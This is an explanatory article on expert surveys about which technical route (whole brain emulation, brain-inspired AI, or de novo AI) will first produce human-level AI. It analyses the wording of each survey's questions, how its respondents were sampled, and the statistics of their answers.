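# Expert surveys on which technical route will first produce human-level AI

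## Three routes to human-level AI and how surveys ask about them

Human-level AI is a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Researchers disagree about when and how the first one will be built. Three technical methods, or routes, have been proposed: copying a human brain into software, using some of the brain's principles in a new design, and engineering intelligence without using the brain as a model. Since about 2009, the organisers of several conferences, and later the forecasting platform Metaculus, have asked people which route will produce human-level AI first.

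Which route succeeds first matters because the routes would produce different machines. Unlike a machine engineered from scratch, a copied brain would come from a particular person and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Its owners could also duplicate it.

### The routes

Whole brain emulation means scanning the structure of a particular brain and using it to build and run a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it and image the slices, probably at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software would then trace the neurons, find the synapses and estimate how each behaves, and a computer would run the resulting model together with a simulated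 body. In an early test, researchers could train an insect or a snail, scan its brain and check whether the model shows the trained responses.

The roadmap also distinguishes emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Strictly applied, the definition fails for chaotic systems, because two copies that start with even a tiny difference drift apart, and the brain is very likely chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

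Brain-inspired AI, which some writers call neuromorphic AI, uses principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. An example would be a general learning program based on the cortex's small circuits and their learning rules. The roadmap mentions such a program as a possible by-product of emulation research.

De novo AI is AI designed without copying a brain. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) describes an early, narrow example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Programs of this kind look ahead some number of moves, estimate the value of each position at that depth, and work backwards, assuming each player picks the best move available. Samuel's program eventually played as well as a good county player, and no part of its method came from a scan or a model of neurons. A more general design is MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, which is a mathematical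 ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* treats emulation as a separate path from programming a machine directly.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) explained de novo AI to respondents by comparing human and artificial brains to birds and planes. Artificial neural networks, and the language models built from them, do not fit neatly into either de novo or brain-inspired AI.

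### Two hard cases

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is ambiguous about whether a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a whole human cortex counts as an emulation if it is built from averages over hundreds of donors and so resembles nobody in particular. Its scale of success includes a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full human range of behaviour and learning, and above that an "individual" emulation, which is more like one particular brain than like any other. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom also say that a simulated organism is not a true emulation if its data describe the species rather than an individual. The two statements may be consistent, since the scale grades what a model does and the exclusion concerns where its data came from, but a survey respondent is unlikely to have worked this out.

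Under the definitions above, the averaged cortex is brain-inspired AI because it copies no particular brain, but it is far closer to biology than a program that borrows one learning rule. The options in the 2011 poll ranged from "extremely close to biology", with whole brain emulation in brackets, to "completely artificial". Someone who expected an averaged cortex could reasonably have circled either the first option or the middle one, "substantially inspired by biology".

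The other hard case is an emulation that researchers finish with the help of advanced AI. According to the roadmap, powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience and so help bring emulation about. An AI system might trace the neurons, work out the missing parameters and correct the model, and the finished emulation might then match a human being. Emulation would have come first if the AI system was still below human level, even though machine learning did much of the work, and second if the system had already reached human level.

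The order therefore depends on where the threshold lies, and the surveys set it differently. In the 2011 poll, a human-level machine had to be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey in which it only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A helper that could do most jobs but lacked, say, scientific creativity would meet the later definition but not the earlier one. If emulation came next, it would count as the first human-level AI under the 2011 definition but not under the later one.

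### Most likely, contributing, or first

Even with clear definitions, a figure such as "20% for emulation" can mean different things depending on the question. A single-choice question gives the share of respondents who think emulation is the most likely route. A multiple-selection question gives the share who think emulation might contribute, and because respondents can mark any number of options, the percentages need not sum to 100. Forecasters on Metaculus estimate the probability that emulation comes first.

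A hypothetical panel of ten people shows how far these can diverge. Each member divides 100% among the routes, assuming human-level AI arrives by one of them, and also says whether emulation might contribute.

| Members | Emulation first | Brain-inspired first | De novo first | Marks as most likely | Might emulation contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Emulation | Yes |
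| 6 | 35% | 25% | 40% | De novo | Yes |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 60% | De novo | Yes |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | De novo | No |

Only one of the ten members thinks emulation is the most likely route, so it gets 10% on a single-choice question. Eight members, or 80%, think it might contribute, but one of them gives it no chance of coming first and expects only that brain scans will be useful to designers of other systems. The average probability that emulation comes first is (50 + 6 × 35 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 26%. The median is 35%, so the result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. De novo AI gets nine of the ten votes with an average probability of 44.5%.

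The single-choice figure is also unstable. If the six members in the second row shifted slightly, to 40% for emulation and 35% for de novo AI, emulation's share of the votes would jump from 10% to 70%, while its average probability would rise from 26% to 29%. A large change between two single-choice polls can therefore come from a small change of opinion. The votes can also stay the same after a large change of opinion, if nobody's favourite changes.

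### Order, date and possibility

Expecting a route to arrive early is different from expecting it to arrive first. Suppose Anna expects emulation in 2060 and de novo AI in 2090, while Ben expects emulation in 2045 and de novo AI in 2035. Ben expects emulation fifteen years earlier than Anna does, but only Anna expects it to come before de novo AI. Even a person's median dates for both routes don't determine the probability that one will come first. That probability also depends on how widely the person spreads the possible dates and on whether the dates are correlated, as they would be if faster computers brought both routes forward.

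Whether a route is feasible is a separate question from whether it will come first. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, brain emulation depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail below which the brain's finer workings can be ignored without changing what it does. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. But someone who is sure that it exists may still expect another route to produce human-level AI first.

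If respondents doubt that human-level AI is possible, their answers also depend on whether the question assumes it will be built. Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of ever existing, and emulation a 40% chance of being first if it does, should answer 40% if the question makes that assumption and 20% if it doesn't. Which route succeeds first may affect whether emulation is ever achieved. According to the roadmap, human-level AI would not rule out emulation but would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for pursuing it.

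### Two forerunners

Two older polls touched on the brain and machine intelligence without asking which route would come first. Michie, of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Grace (2015) writes in *Michie and overoptimism* that it came three decades before any other survey on human-level AI that she and her colleagues knew of. Little is known about the method, and AI Impacts, a project that collects such polls, notes on its *Michie Survey* page that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

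The respondents estimated how many years away four developments were: computing at the level of adult human intelligence, a significant industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to brain studies, and contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence. The last is closest to the question of routes, but it concerns only when brain studies would begin to help machine intelligence. A scientist could answer "ten years" and still expect brain studies to contribute almost nothing to the first human-level machine.

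For adult human intelligence, Müller and Bostrom give the answers as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Grace remarked in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been refuted. That fits this reading, since 44 of the 62 answers (71%) were fifty years or more.

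The other forerunner is a set of votes at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 to mark fifty years since the summer project that gave the field its name. Over three days, participants answered 39 multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three votes from the first day. In one, participants estimated the earliest date at which people would understand the brain's basic operations (mental steps) well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. In another, they estimated the earliest date at which people would understand the brain's architecture (how its organisational control is structured) well enough to do so.

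| Earliest date | Basic operations (89 votes) | Architecture (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Already | 5 (6%) | not offered |
| Within 10 years | 11 (12%) | 12 (11%) |
| Within 25 years | 9 (10%) | 15 (14%) |
| Within 50 years | 19 (21%) | 24 (22%) |
| Later | 26 (29%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 19 (21%) | 15 (14%) |

A participant could vote "never" on the mental steps and still expect emulation to come first. The roadmap's central hypothesis is that emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but only a limited understanding of how the whole produces thought. De novo AI does not need an understanding of the brain either, so a late date is not evidence about its chances. The votes are most relevant to designs that imitate the brain's way of thinking, but even for those they give only a date and do not compare routes.

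The remaining published vote was on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", so the results combine opinions about when this could happen with opinions about whether it could. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) relays researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

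The later surveys asked more directly about the choice of method, though the form of the question varied. The 2009 wording in the table below follows Sandberg and Bostrom's description.

| Year | Survey | Respondents | Form of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Poll of computer scientists | 67 in Britain and the United States | Years until brain studies contribute to machine intelligence |
| 2006 | AI@50 votes | Conference participants; 89 and 110 votes | Earliest date of sufficient understanding of the brain |
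| 2009 | AGI-09 conference survey | 21 participants | Approach most likely to succeed, from a list of specific methods |
| 2011 | Oxford conference poll | 35 participants, of whom 32 answered on routes | Single choice among three routes |
| 2012–2013 | Survey of four groups | 170 responses from about 550 people invited | Multiple selection from 17 options |
| Ongoing | Metaculus | Anyone who forecasts on the question | Probability that emulation comes first |

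## The 2011 Oxford poll, which asked for one route

Of these surveys, only the Oxford poll made people choose between emulation, brain-inspired AI and de novo AI. Sandberg and Bostrom ran it on 16 January 2011 at the Winter Intelligence conference, a long weekend of talks for philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers. That day's session was about the future of machine intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute's programme included speakers whose work was close to each route. Moshe Looks of Google spoke on simple statistical models, and Demis Hassabis, then at University College London, spoke on combining systems neuroscience with machine learning. Randal Koene, of the emulation group Carboncopies, spoke on "substrate independent minds", minds that could run on something other than a brain.

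### The question and the answers

The form's definition of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covered virtually all cognitive tasks and explicitly included scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. A working emulation would have common sense and social skills from the start, whereas an engineered system could be good at science and still lack them. The definition may therefore have slightly favoured emulation.

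Question 5 read, "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Respondents had to circle the most likely of three options: "Extremely close to biology", "Substantially inspired by biology" or "Completely artificial". The first option included whole brain emulation and "uploading" in brackets.

Of the 32 people who answered, eight circled emulation (25%), 12 circled the brain-inspired option (37.5%) and 12 circled "completely artificial" (37.5%).

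Question 2, on who would build the first HLMI, included an instruction to assume that HLMI was possible. Question 5 did not, though it was worded as if HLMI would be built. Two of the 35 respondents gave answers about dates that implied HLMI would never exist. They may be among the three who skipped question 5, but the published results do not link each person's answers across questions.

### How much 32 answers can show

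Sandberg and Bostrom found that the result could not be told apart from an even split. They did not publish the calculation, but a chi-square test gives the same answer. If the three options were equally popular, each would get 32/3, or about 10.67, of the answers on average. The test squares each difference from that number, divides by the number, and adds up the results:

(8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + 2 × (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 = 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.0

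There are 2 degrees of freedom, because any two of the counts determine the third. The p-value is about 0.61, so if the options were equally popular, about six samples in ten would be at least this uneven.

This is weak evidence that opinion was evenly divided, because a test on 32 answers misses quite large differences. If 16 people had circled one option and 8 each of the others, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level (chi-square 4.0, p about 0.14). If the other two options had tied, emulation would have needed to fall to 4 votes, against 14 for each of the others, for the result to be significant (chi-square 6.25, p about 0.04).

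A confidence interval for emulation's 25% gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The textbook formula gives 10% to 40%, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula often claims too much. With a true share of one half and a sample of 40, for instance, its "95%" interval contains the true share only 91.9% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative that behaves much like it. For X answers out of n, with p = X/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

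(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 8 out of 32, the interval is 27.7% ± 14.4 points, or about 13% to 42%. This range includes one third, so emulation could have been as popular as the other options, or more popular, among the wider group the respondents came from. A majority of that group is unlikely to have favoured emulation, because one half is above the range.

Both calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of independent opinions, which they were not. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt" because of the small number of responses, the simple design, the limits of the questionnaire and the presence of visiting groups whose members probably thought alike. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), added in *When will we get our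 robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

### From votes to probabilities

Even a larger and better sample would have shown only emulation's share of the votes, not its average probability. The votes do limit what that average could be. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out such limits for yes/no questions, and Das, Dominitz and van Soest (1998), in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two options. One of the response rules they considered is the one printed on the Oxford form, that people pick the option they consider most probable.

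The same reasoning gives limits for the Oxford poll. Suppose each respondent divides 100% among the three routes, as the hypothetical panel members did, and circles the route with the largest share.

1. A person who circled emulation gave it at least 1/3. If the largest of three shares were below 1/3, the three could not add up to 1. The person may have given it as much as 1.
2. A person who circled something else gave emulation at most 1/2. The circled option has at least as large a share, and the two together cannot exceed 1. The person may have given emulation 0.
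3. The lowest possible average therefore has the 8 emulation voters at 1/3 and the other 24 at 0: (8 × 1/3 + 24 × 0)/32 = 1/12, or about 8.3%.
4. The highest possible average has the 8 at 1 and the other 24 at 1/2: (8 × 1 + 24 × 1/2)/32 = 20/32, or 62.5%.

An average exactly at either of these limits would require some respondents to be tied between options, but a tiny preference is enough to break a tie, so the average can come arbitrarily close to either limit. More generally, if a share s of respondents circles one of K options, the average probability for that option lies between s/K and (1 + s)/2. Adding a third option therefore lowers the bottom limit but doesn't change the top one. If 25% had circled an answer to a yes/no question, the average probability for that answer would have been between 12.5% and 62.5%.

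| Option | Votes | Share of votes | 95% Wilson interval for the share | Possible average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 8 | 25% | 13% to 42% | 8.3% to 62.5% |
| Brain-inspired | 12 | 37.5% | 23% to 55% | 12.5% to 68.75% |
| Completely artificial | 12 | 37.5% | 23% to 55% | 12.5% to 68.75% |

The ranges in the last column overlap so much that the votes do not show which route had the highest average probability. Emulation got the fewest votes, but it would have had the highest average if its eight supporters were certain of it and everyone else gave it 49%. Its median probability could have been anywhere from zero to 50%, since 24 of the 32 respondents gave it at most 50%.

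These limits describe the 32 people who answered. If they were a random sample of a wider group, the limits for that group must also include sampling error. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval in the same formulas widens the range for emulation to about 4% to 71%.

An average near either end of the possible range would require an unusual set of answers. For it to be 8.3%, three quarters of the respondents would have to rule out emulation while its supporters barely preferred it to the alternatives. If supporters gave emulation 60% on average and the others gave it 15%, the overall average would be 26%, close to its share of votes. But those figures are guesses, because the form didn't measure how confident respondents were about the route. It could have, since respondents gave probabilities on other questions, including which type of organisation might build HLMI first, what kind of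 consequences it would have, and whether IBM's Watson computer would win at the quiz show Jeopardy the following month.

It is also possible that some people did not follow the instruction to circle the most likely option. "How similar" suggests a scale, and the options ran in order from most to least biological. Das and colleagues point out that when options are ordered, people may instead choose the one that contains the median of their expectations. For example, someone might give 40% to emulation, 15% to brain-inspired AI and 45% to a completely artificial design. Following the instruction, this person would circle "completely artificial". Choosing by the median, they would circle "substantially inspired by biology", the least likely of the three. If everyone had chosen by the median, the limits for emulation would be 12.5% and 62.5%. The instruction was clear, so probably only a few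 people did.

### What the options covered

The label "extremely close to biology" describes a degree of likeness, but the words in brackets name a method. A machine that fits one description usually fits the other, but the averaged cortex described earlier fits only one. Sandberg and Bostrom did not keep to one reading themselves. They reported that eight people chose "very biologically inspired machine intelligence", a phrase that would also suit many machines that are not emulations.

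"Uploading" adds another complication, because people often use the word for moving a person's mind into a computer. A respondent might think that a scanned brain could do any job and still doubt that the result would be conscious, or would be the same person. The term "whole brain emulation" leaves this open too, and the Oxford form did not specify which sense it meant. When Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed one of the 2011 conference speakers in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he had to specify which of the 2008 roadmap's criteria of success he meant. He chose "social role-fit emulation" to set questions of consciousness aside.

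The middle option, "substantially inspired by biology", covered a wide range of projects. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* quotes Hassabis, some months before the conference, as interested in the brain's algorithms and not in how neurons and synapses carry them out. A machine built on that plan would fit the middle option, and on many readings the averaged cortex would too. These two projects need different data and different amounts of computing power, but a vote for the middle option does not distinguish between them.

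The options also left a gap between "substantially inspired" and "completely artificial". An engineer who expected a design with one or two ideas from neuroscience and the rest from mathematics had no accurate option to circle. Neither did someone who expected a combination of several methods, the kind of answer that was popular at the AGI-09 conference.

The question also differs slightly from one about routes because it was about likeness. An automated search might produce a machine that works much as the brain does, even if its makers never studied a brain. The route would be de novo, but a respondent who expected such a machine could reasonably have circled one of the biological options.

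The result depends on how the options are grouped. Adding the middle option to emulation gives 20 votes for some form of biology and 12 for a completely artificial design, while adding it to "completely artificial" gives 24 votes to emulation's 8. Sandberg's blog post used the first grouping and described participants as "fairly evenly distributed" between biologically inspired and completely artificial AI. That description doesn't show that emulation was the least popular of the three options.

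### Fields, dates and milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted respondents into four groups: philosophy, AI and robotics, general computer science, and other academic fields and business. The groups did not differ significantly in the type of AI they expected. Merging the four groups into two also showed no significant difference.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. Six respondents were philosophers, eight worked in AI and robotics and eight in computer science and engineering, so only a very large difference would have shown up. Sandberg and Bostrom used analysis of variance, which compares group averages, so they must have turned the options into numbers, perhaps 1, 2 and 3. On such a scale, a group divided equally between emulation and completely artificial designs has the same average as a group in which everyone circled the middle option. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*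 notes that the published results also omit the numbers of cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, whose views on emulation would be especially interesting.

Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for correlations between answers to different questions, using a stricter threshold because there were so many pairs. Only three correlations passed, and none involved the choice of route, so respondents who expected emulation did not detectably differ from the others in when they expected HLMI. But all three were 0.64 or higher, and with so few respondents, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

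Emulation was more prominent in the answers to question 4, which asked for any milestone that would make respondents expect HLMI within five years. Sandberg and Bostrom list 24 answers, and seven mention emulating an animal: a mouse, a dog, a monkey (twice), an unspecified primate and an unspecified mammal (twice). An eighth mentions whole brain emulation. Presumably these respondents thought that a working monkey emulation would prove the method, and that the main task left would be to apply it to a larger brain.

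Such an answer is compatible with any answer to question 5, since the respondent may still expect an engineered system before anyone emulates a monkey. Most of the seven also named milestones unrelated to emulation, such as an AI passing the Turing test or matching the best human mathematicians. One respondent named both an emulated monkey, if no legal regulation prevented it, and an AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a crow that scientists had built from theory without emulation.

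## Two surveys that asked which approaches would contribute

The Oxford form let respondents choose only one of three routes. Two other surveys, in 2009 and 2012–2013, asked about research approaches instead. Most of these approaches are narrower than a route, and respondents could support one without expecting it to produce human-level AI by itself.

### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, summarises a survey of 21 participants in AGI-09, a conference held in Washington DC in March 2009 for researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the part of the AI field that aims directly at general ability. Eleven of the 21 were at universities, six of them as PhD students. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations, two were researchers at large corporations,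 one was an administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen reported that they were actively doing AI research.

The questionnaire was adapted from earlier expert elicitations, in which researchers question a small number of specialists in detail. According to Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, the main model was an elicitation about the effect of aerosols on the climate. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that participants answered a standard set of questions and then follow-up questions that differed from person to person. This format is better for revealing reasons and disagreements than for measuring how many people hold each view.

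One question was about software paradigms, and it offered eight:

| Paradigm | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Formal neural networks | Simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of their connections |
| Probability theory | Working out how likely each conclusion is, given the evidence |
| Uncertain logic | Rules of inference for statements that are only partly certain |
| Evolutionary learning | Varying candidate programs and keeping the ones that do best |
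| Large hand-coded knowledge base | Facts that people write in by hand |
| Mathematical theory | Deriving a design from a formal theory of intelligence |
| Nonlinear dynamical systems | Equations for a state that changes over time, in which small causes can have large effects |
| Integrative design | A combination of several paradigms |

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal article on the survey, that a majority favoured an integrative approach over one centred on a particular technique. AI Impacts calls it a strong majority. Among the single techniques, probability theory had the most support, but none had strong support from more than a few people, so its lead could be very small. If 21 people had each backed one of the seven techniques, the average would have been three supporters, and a technique could have come first with four.

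The published accounts differ on what the survey asked. The magazine summary puts the result under a heading about which technical approach will achieve human-level AI first, but its introduction describes the question as which work researchers should prioritise. AI Impacts describes the question as which paradigm would underlie the first AGIs, and reports the result as a judgement about which designs were more likely to "contribute critically". Someone could answer these questions differently, for example by expecting neural networks to come first but still advising funders to support neglected alternatives.

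Several respondents wanted modest sums to go to a variety of groups with different approaches, and several pointed out that large efforts guided by a single paradigm, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, had failed. Wanting a variety of projects doesn't imply expecting the successful machine to combine their methods, because a person who thinks that only one technique will work, but doesn't know which, also has a good reason to fund several.

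The integrative option also had an advantage over the others because it could include any of them. Someone who expected probability theory to contribute nine tenths of what was needed, and evolutionary learning the rest, had a good reason to choose it. Votes for it give little information about the route. An integrative design could be brain-inspired AI, such as one that combined a learning rule from the cortex with hand-coded knowledge, or de novo AI, such as one that combined logic with probability theory.

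Goertzel and colleagues asked about emulation separately from the eight paradigms. The question was whether it would be best to emulate the human brain as closely as possible or whether other approaches were better. Their magazine summary gives no count of the answers. Even a count would be hard to compare with the Oxford poll's 25%, because "best" could mean fastest, safest or most useful, and because someone who wanted to stay close to the brain might have had a brain-inspired design in mind. They also asked whether the first AGIs would need bodies or quantum computing, and whether a brain emulation would be conscious. On bodies, a few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the way to AGI, while the rest thought it probably unnecessary.

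One respondent, discussing whether a machine would pass the Turing test before it did Nobel-quality science, thought it was probably easier to make a machine that thinks creatively than one that imitates the many behaviours of a human mind. Some of those behaviours, such as boredom and wandering attention, would get in the way of science. This is a good reason not to design a machine with human quirks, but it is a weaker argument against emulation, because a copied brain would have those quirks without anyone designing them.

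### Seventeen options in the 2012–2013 survey

Müller and Bostrom began sending out their questionnaire in November 2012. They sent it to participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012 (the AGI group), the 100 most-cited living AI authors (the TOP100 group), people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

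Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by its ability to do most human professions because they wanted a behavioural definition. They chose a new term so that respondents would not associate it with any particular camp. They later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in.

Some respondents found other gaps in the definition. One pointed out, in *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the website of the PT-AI philosophy conference, that a machine might meet it by combining narrow techniques, such as programs for medical diagnosis and legal work, without being generally intelligent. Another asked whether a system programmed for a single profession would count, or whether it had to learn the job as a person does. On the more lenient reading, a large enough bundle of specialist programs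 would be HLMI. Emulation has no such shortcut, because a copied brain that works at all should be able to learn many jobs. This definition may therefore have slightly favoured engineered systems, whereas the 2011 definition may have slightly favoured emulation.

Question 1 asked for "the research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI", and respondents could mark as many as they liked. The form listed 14 named approaches alphabetically, with whole brain emulation last, and then three more general options.

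| Option | Share of responses | Reconstructed number, out of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 |
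| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute to this aim | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | 4 or 5 |

The counts in the last column were reconstructed from the percentages, because Müller and Bostrom's paper gives no counts for this question and refers readers to a companion website for the raw data. They received 170 responses, but the percentages fit a total of 169 better, presumably because one respondent left question 1 blank. For example, cognitive science is reported as 47.9%, which is 81 out of 169, whereas 81 out of 170 would be 47.6% and 82 would be 48.2%. A total of 169 gives a whole number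 for every option except Bayesian nets, which is reported as 2.6%, while four selections would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. The 2.6% also appears on PT-AI's results page and in the copy of the paper that Müller and Bostrom reposted in 2025, so a misprint is unlikely.

Müller and Bostrom put the question first partly to "prime" respondents, so that they would think about what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. Finding out which approach people favoured was not the main aim. They described the options as an eclectic mix from many sources and "not of much significance". Priming only required a list that reminded people of the possible ingredients, and the form did not define any of them, including whole brain emulation.

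They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a particular approach expected HLMI at a different time, for instance whether those who thought embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlations. But respondents typically marked many approaches, so the supporters of one were often supporters of several others, which would make any difference between them harder to detect.

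### What a mark does and does not mean

The 17 percentages add up to 473.5%, or about 4.7 marks per response, so adding the percentages for related options can count the same respondent more than once. For example, 42.0% marked computational neuroscience and 29.0% marked emulation. The share who marked at least one of these brain-related options could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone who marked emulation also marked computational neuroscience, to 71%, if nobody marked both.

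Emulation is also the only one of the three routes among the 17 options. "Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" is close to brain-inspired AI, but an engineer could use such an algorithm as a small part of an otherwise artificial design. Cognitive science is a field of study, and faster hardware and large datasets are resources. Hardware got more marks than emulation, but the two were hardly alternatives. Running a model of a whole brain would take a lot of computing power, so someone who was certain that emulation would come first could sensibly have marked both.

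The wording makes the marks harder to interpret still. "Might" suggests a low bar and "the most" a high one, so two people with the same opinions could have marked different numbers of options. Suppose people marked emulation whenever they thought its probability of coming first was at least some threshold t. Those who left it unmarked must then have put the probability below t. If a share s of respondents marked it, the average probability is below

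s + (1 − s) × t

With s = 0.29 and a threshold of 20%, the average is below 43% (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.20). With a threshold of one third, it is below 53%. There is no useful lower limit, because people could have marked emulation for its contribution alone, as one member of the hypothetical panel did. The same applies to artificial neural networks. They led emulation by about 11 points, so more people thought they might be important, but either approach could have the higher average probability of coming first.

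Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories commented that emulation would need several breakthroughs in measuring the brain. He was more hopeful about brain-inspired computing, because fairly simple algorithms already explained some brain regions: reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward, for the basal ganglia, and a type of control theory for the cerebellum. He expected researchers to discover the principles behind the remaining regions between 2015 and 2019 and to build HLMI between 2017 and 2025. His comment clearly puts brain-inspired AI first, which would not have been apparent if he had only marked both approaches on a form.

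Another respondent thought HLMI could come either from "reverse engineering" the human brain or from invention, and wanted researchers to try both because they were unsure which would succeed. Someone else would have preferred to describe the most probable scenario by placing the listed approaches and major breakthroughs on a timeline. Such answers would have shown the order of events and how one approach helps another, but they would have been much harder to summarise.

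Small differences in the labels may have strongly affected the answers. Probability theory was the most popular single technique at AGI-09, while Bayesian nets (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) came last here. Bayesian nets are only one tool within probability theory, so the two results needn't conflict. At least 52 of the 59 people who marked "embodied systems" did not mark "robotics", though many embodied systems are robots. One respondent wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Another expected a combination of logic, swarms and evolution but left "integrated cognitive architectures" unmarked because they understood the phrase differently. The 42.0% for that option is therefore not comparable with the majority for integrative designs at AGI-09.

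### Who marked emulation

Müller and Bostrom found a significant difference between the groups on only one option, emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and nobody in the TOP100 group marked. Their paper gives no figures for the other two groups, but one can calculate a combined figure for them.

1. A share of 29.0% of 169 responses is 49 selections.
2. The AGI group gave 72 responses, and 33 is the only whole number that gives 46% of them when rounded.
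3. None of the other 16 selections came from the TOP100 group, so all 16 came from the philosophy conference and the Greek association, which together had 69 respondents.

| Group | Responses | Marked emulation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI group | 72 | about 33 | 46% (published) |
| Philosophy conference and Greek association | 69 | about 16 | about 23% (reconstructed) |
| TOP100 group | 29 | 0 | 0% (published) |
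| Everyone outside the AGI group | 98 | about 16 | about 16% (reconstructed) |

The AGI group provided 42% of the responses but about two thirds of the selections for emulation. Without that group, emulation's share would have been about 16%, not 29%. If opinions within each group had been the same but the AGI group had made up one fifth of the sample, emulation's share would have been about 22%. If the group had made up three fifths, the share would have been about 34%.

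These numbers are also slightly uncertain because a few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their responses once for each group. Some of the 16 selections outside the AGI group may therefore have come from people who were also in it.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* questions the survey's dates because the sample included AGI researchers, who might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. The groups' median years for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by at most ten years, from 2040 for the AGI group to 2050 for the TOP100 group and the Greek association. The make-up of the sample matters much more for emulation, because almost half of one group chose it and nobody in another group did.

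Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between those two groups. If the 33 selections had fallen at random among their 101 responses, the probability of all of them landing in the AGI group would have been less than one in a million. The TOP100 group also differed from the other two groups. If the 16 selections outside the AGI group had fallen at random among the 98 responses, the probability of none coming from the TOP100 group would have been about one in 500. So the gap seems to reflect unusually low interest in emulation among the highly cited authors as well as unusually high interest in the AGI group.

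Zero out of 29 does not mean that no highly cited author would have marked emulation. If the true share in a large group is p, the probability that 29 randomly chosen members all leave it unmarked is (1 − p)²⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.098

The true share could therefore be as high as about 10%. If we consider only the 100 authors who received the questionnaire, the limit is slightly lower, at eight authors, because 29 answers cover a good part of the group. Both limits assume that the authors who replied were similar to those who did not.

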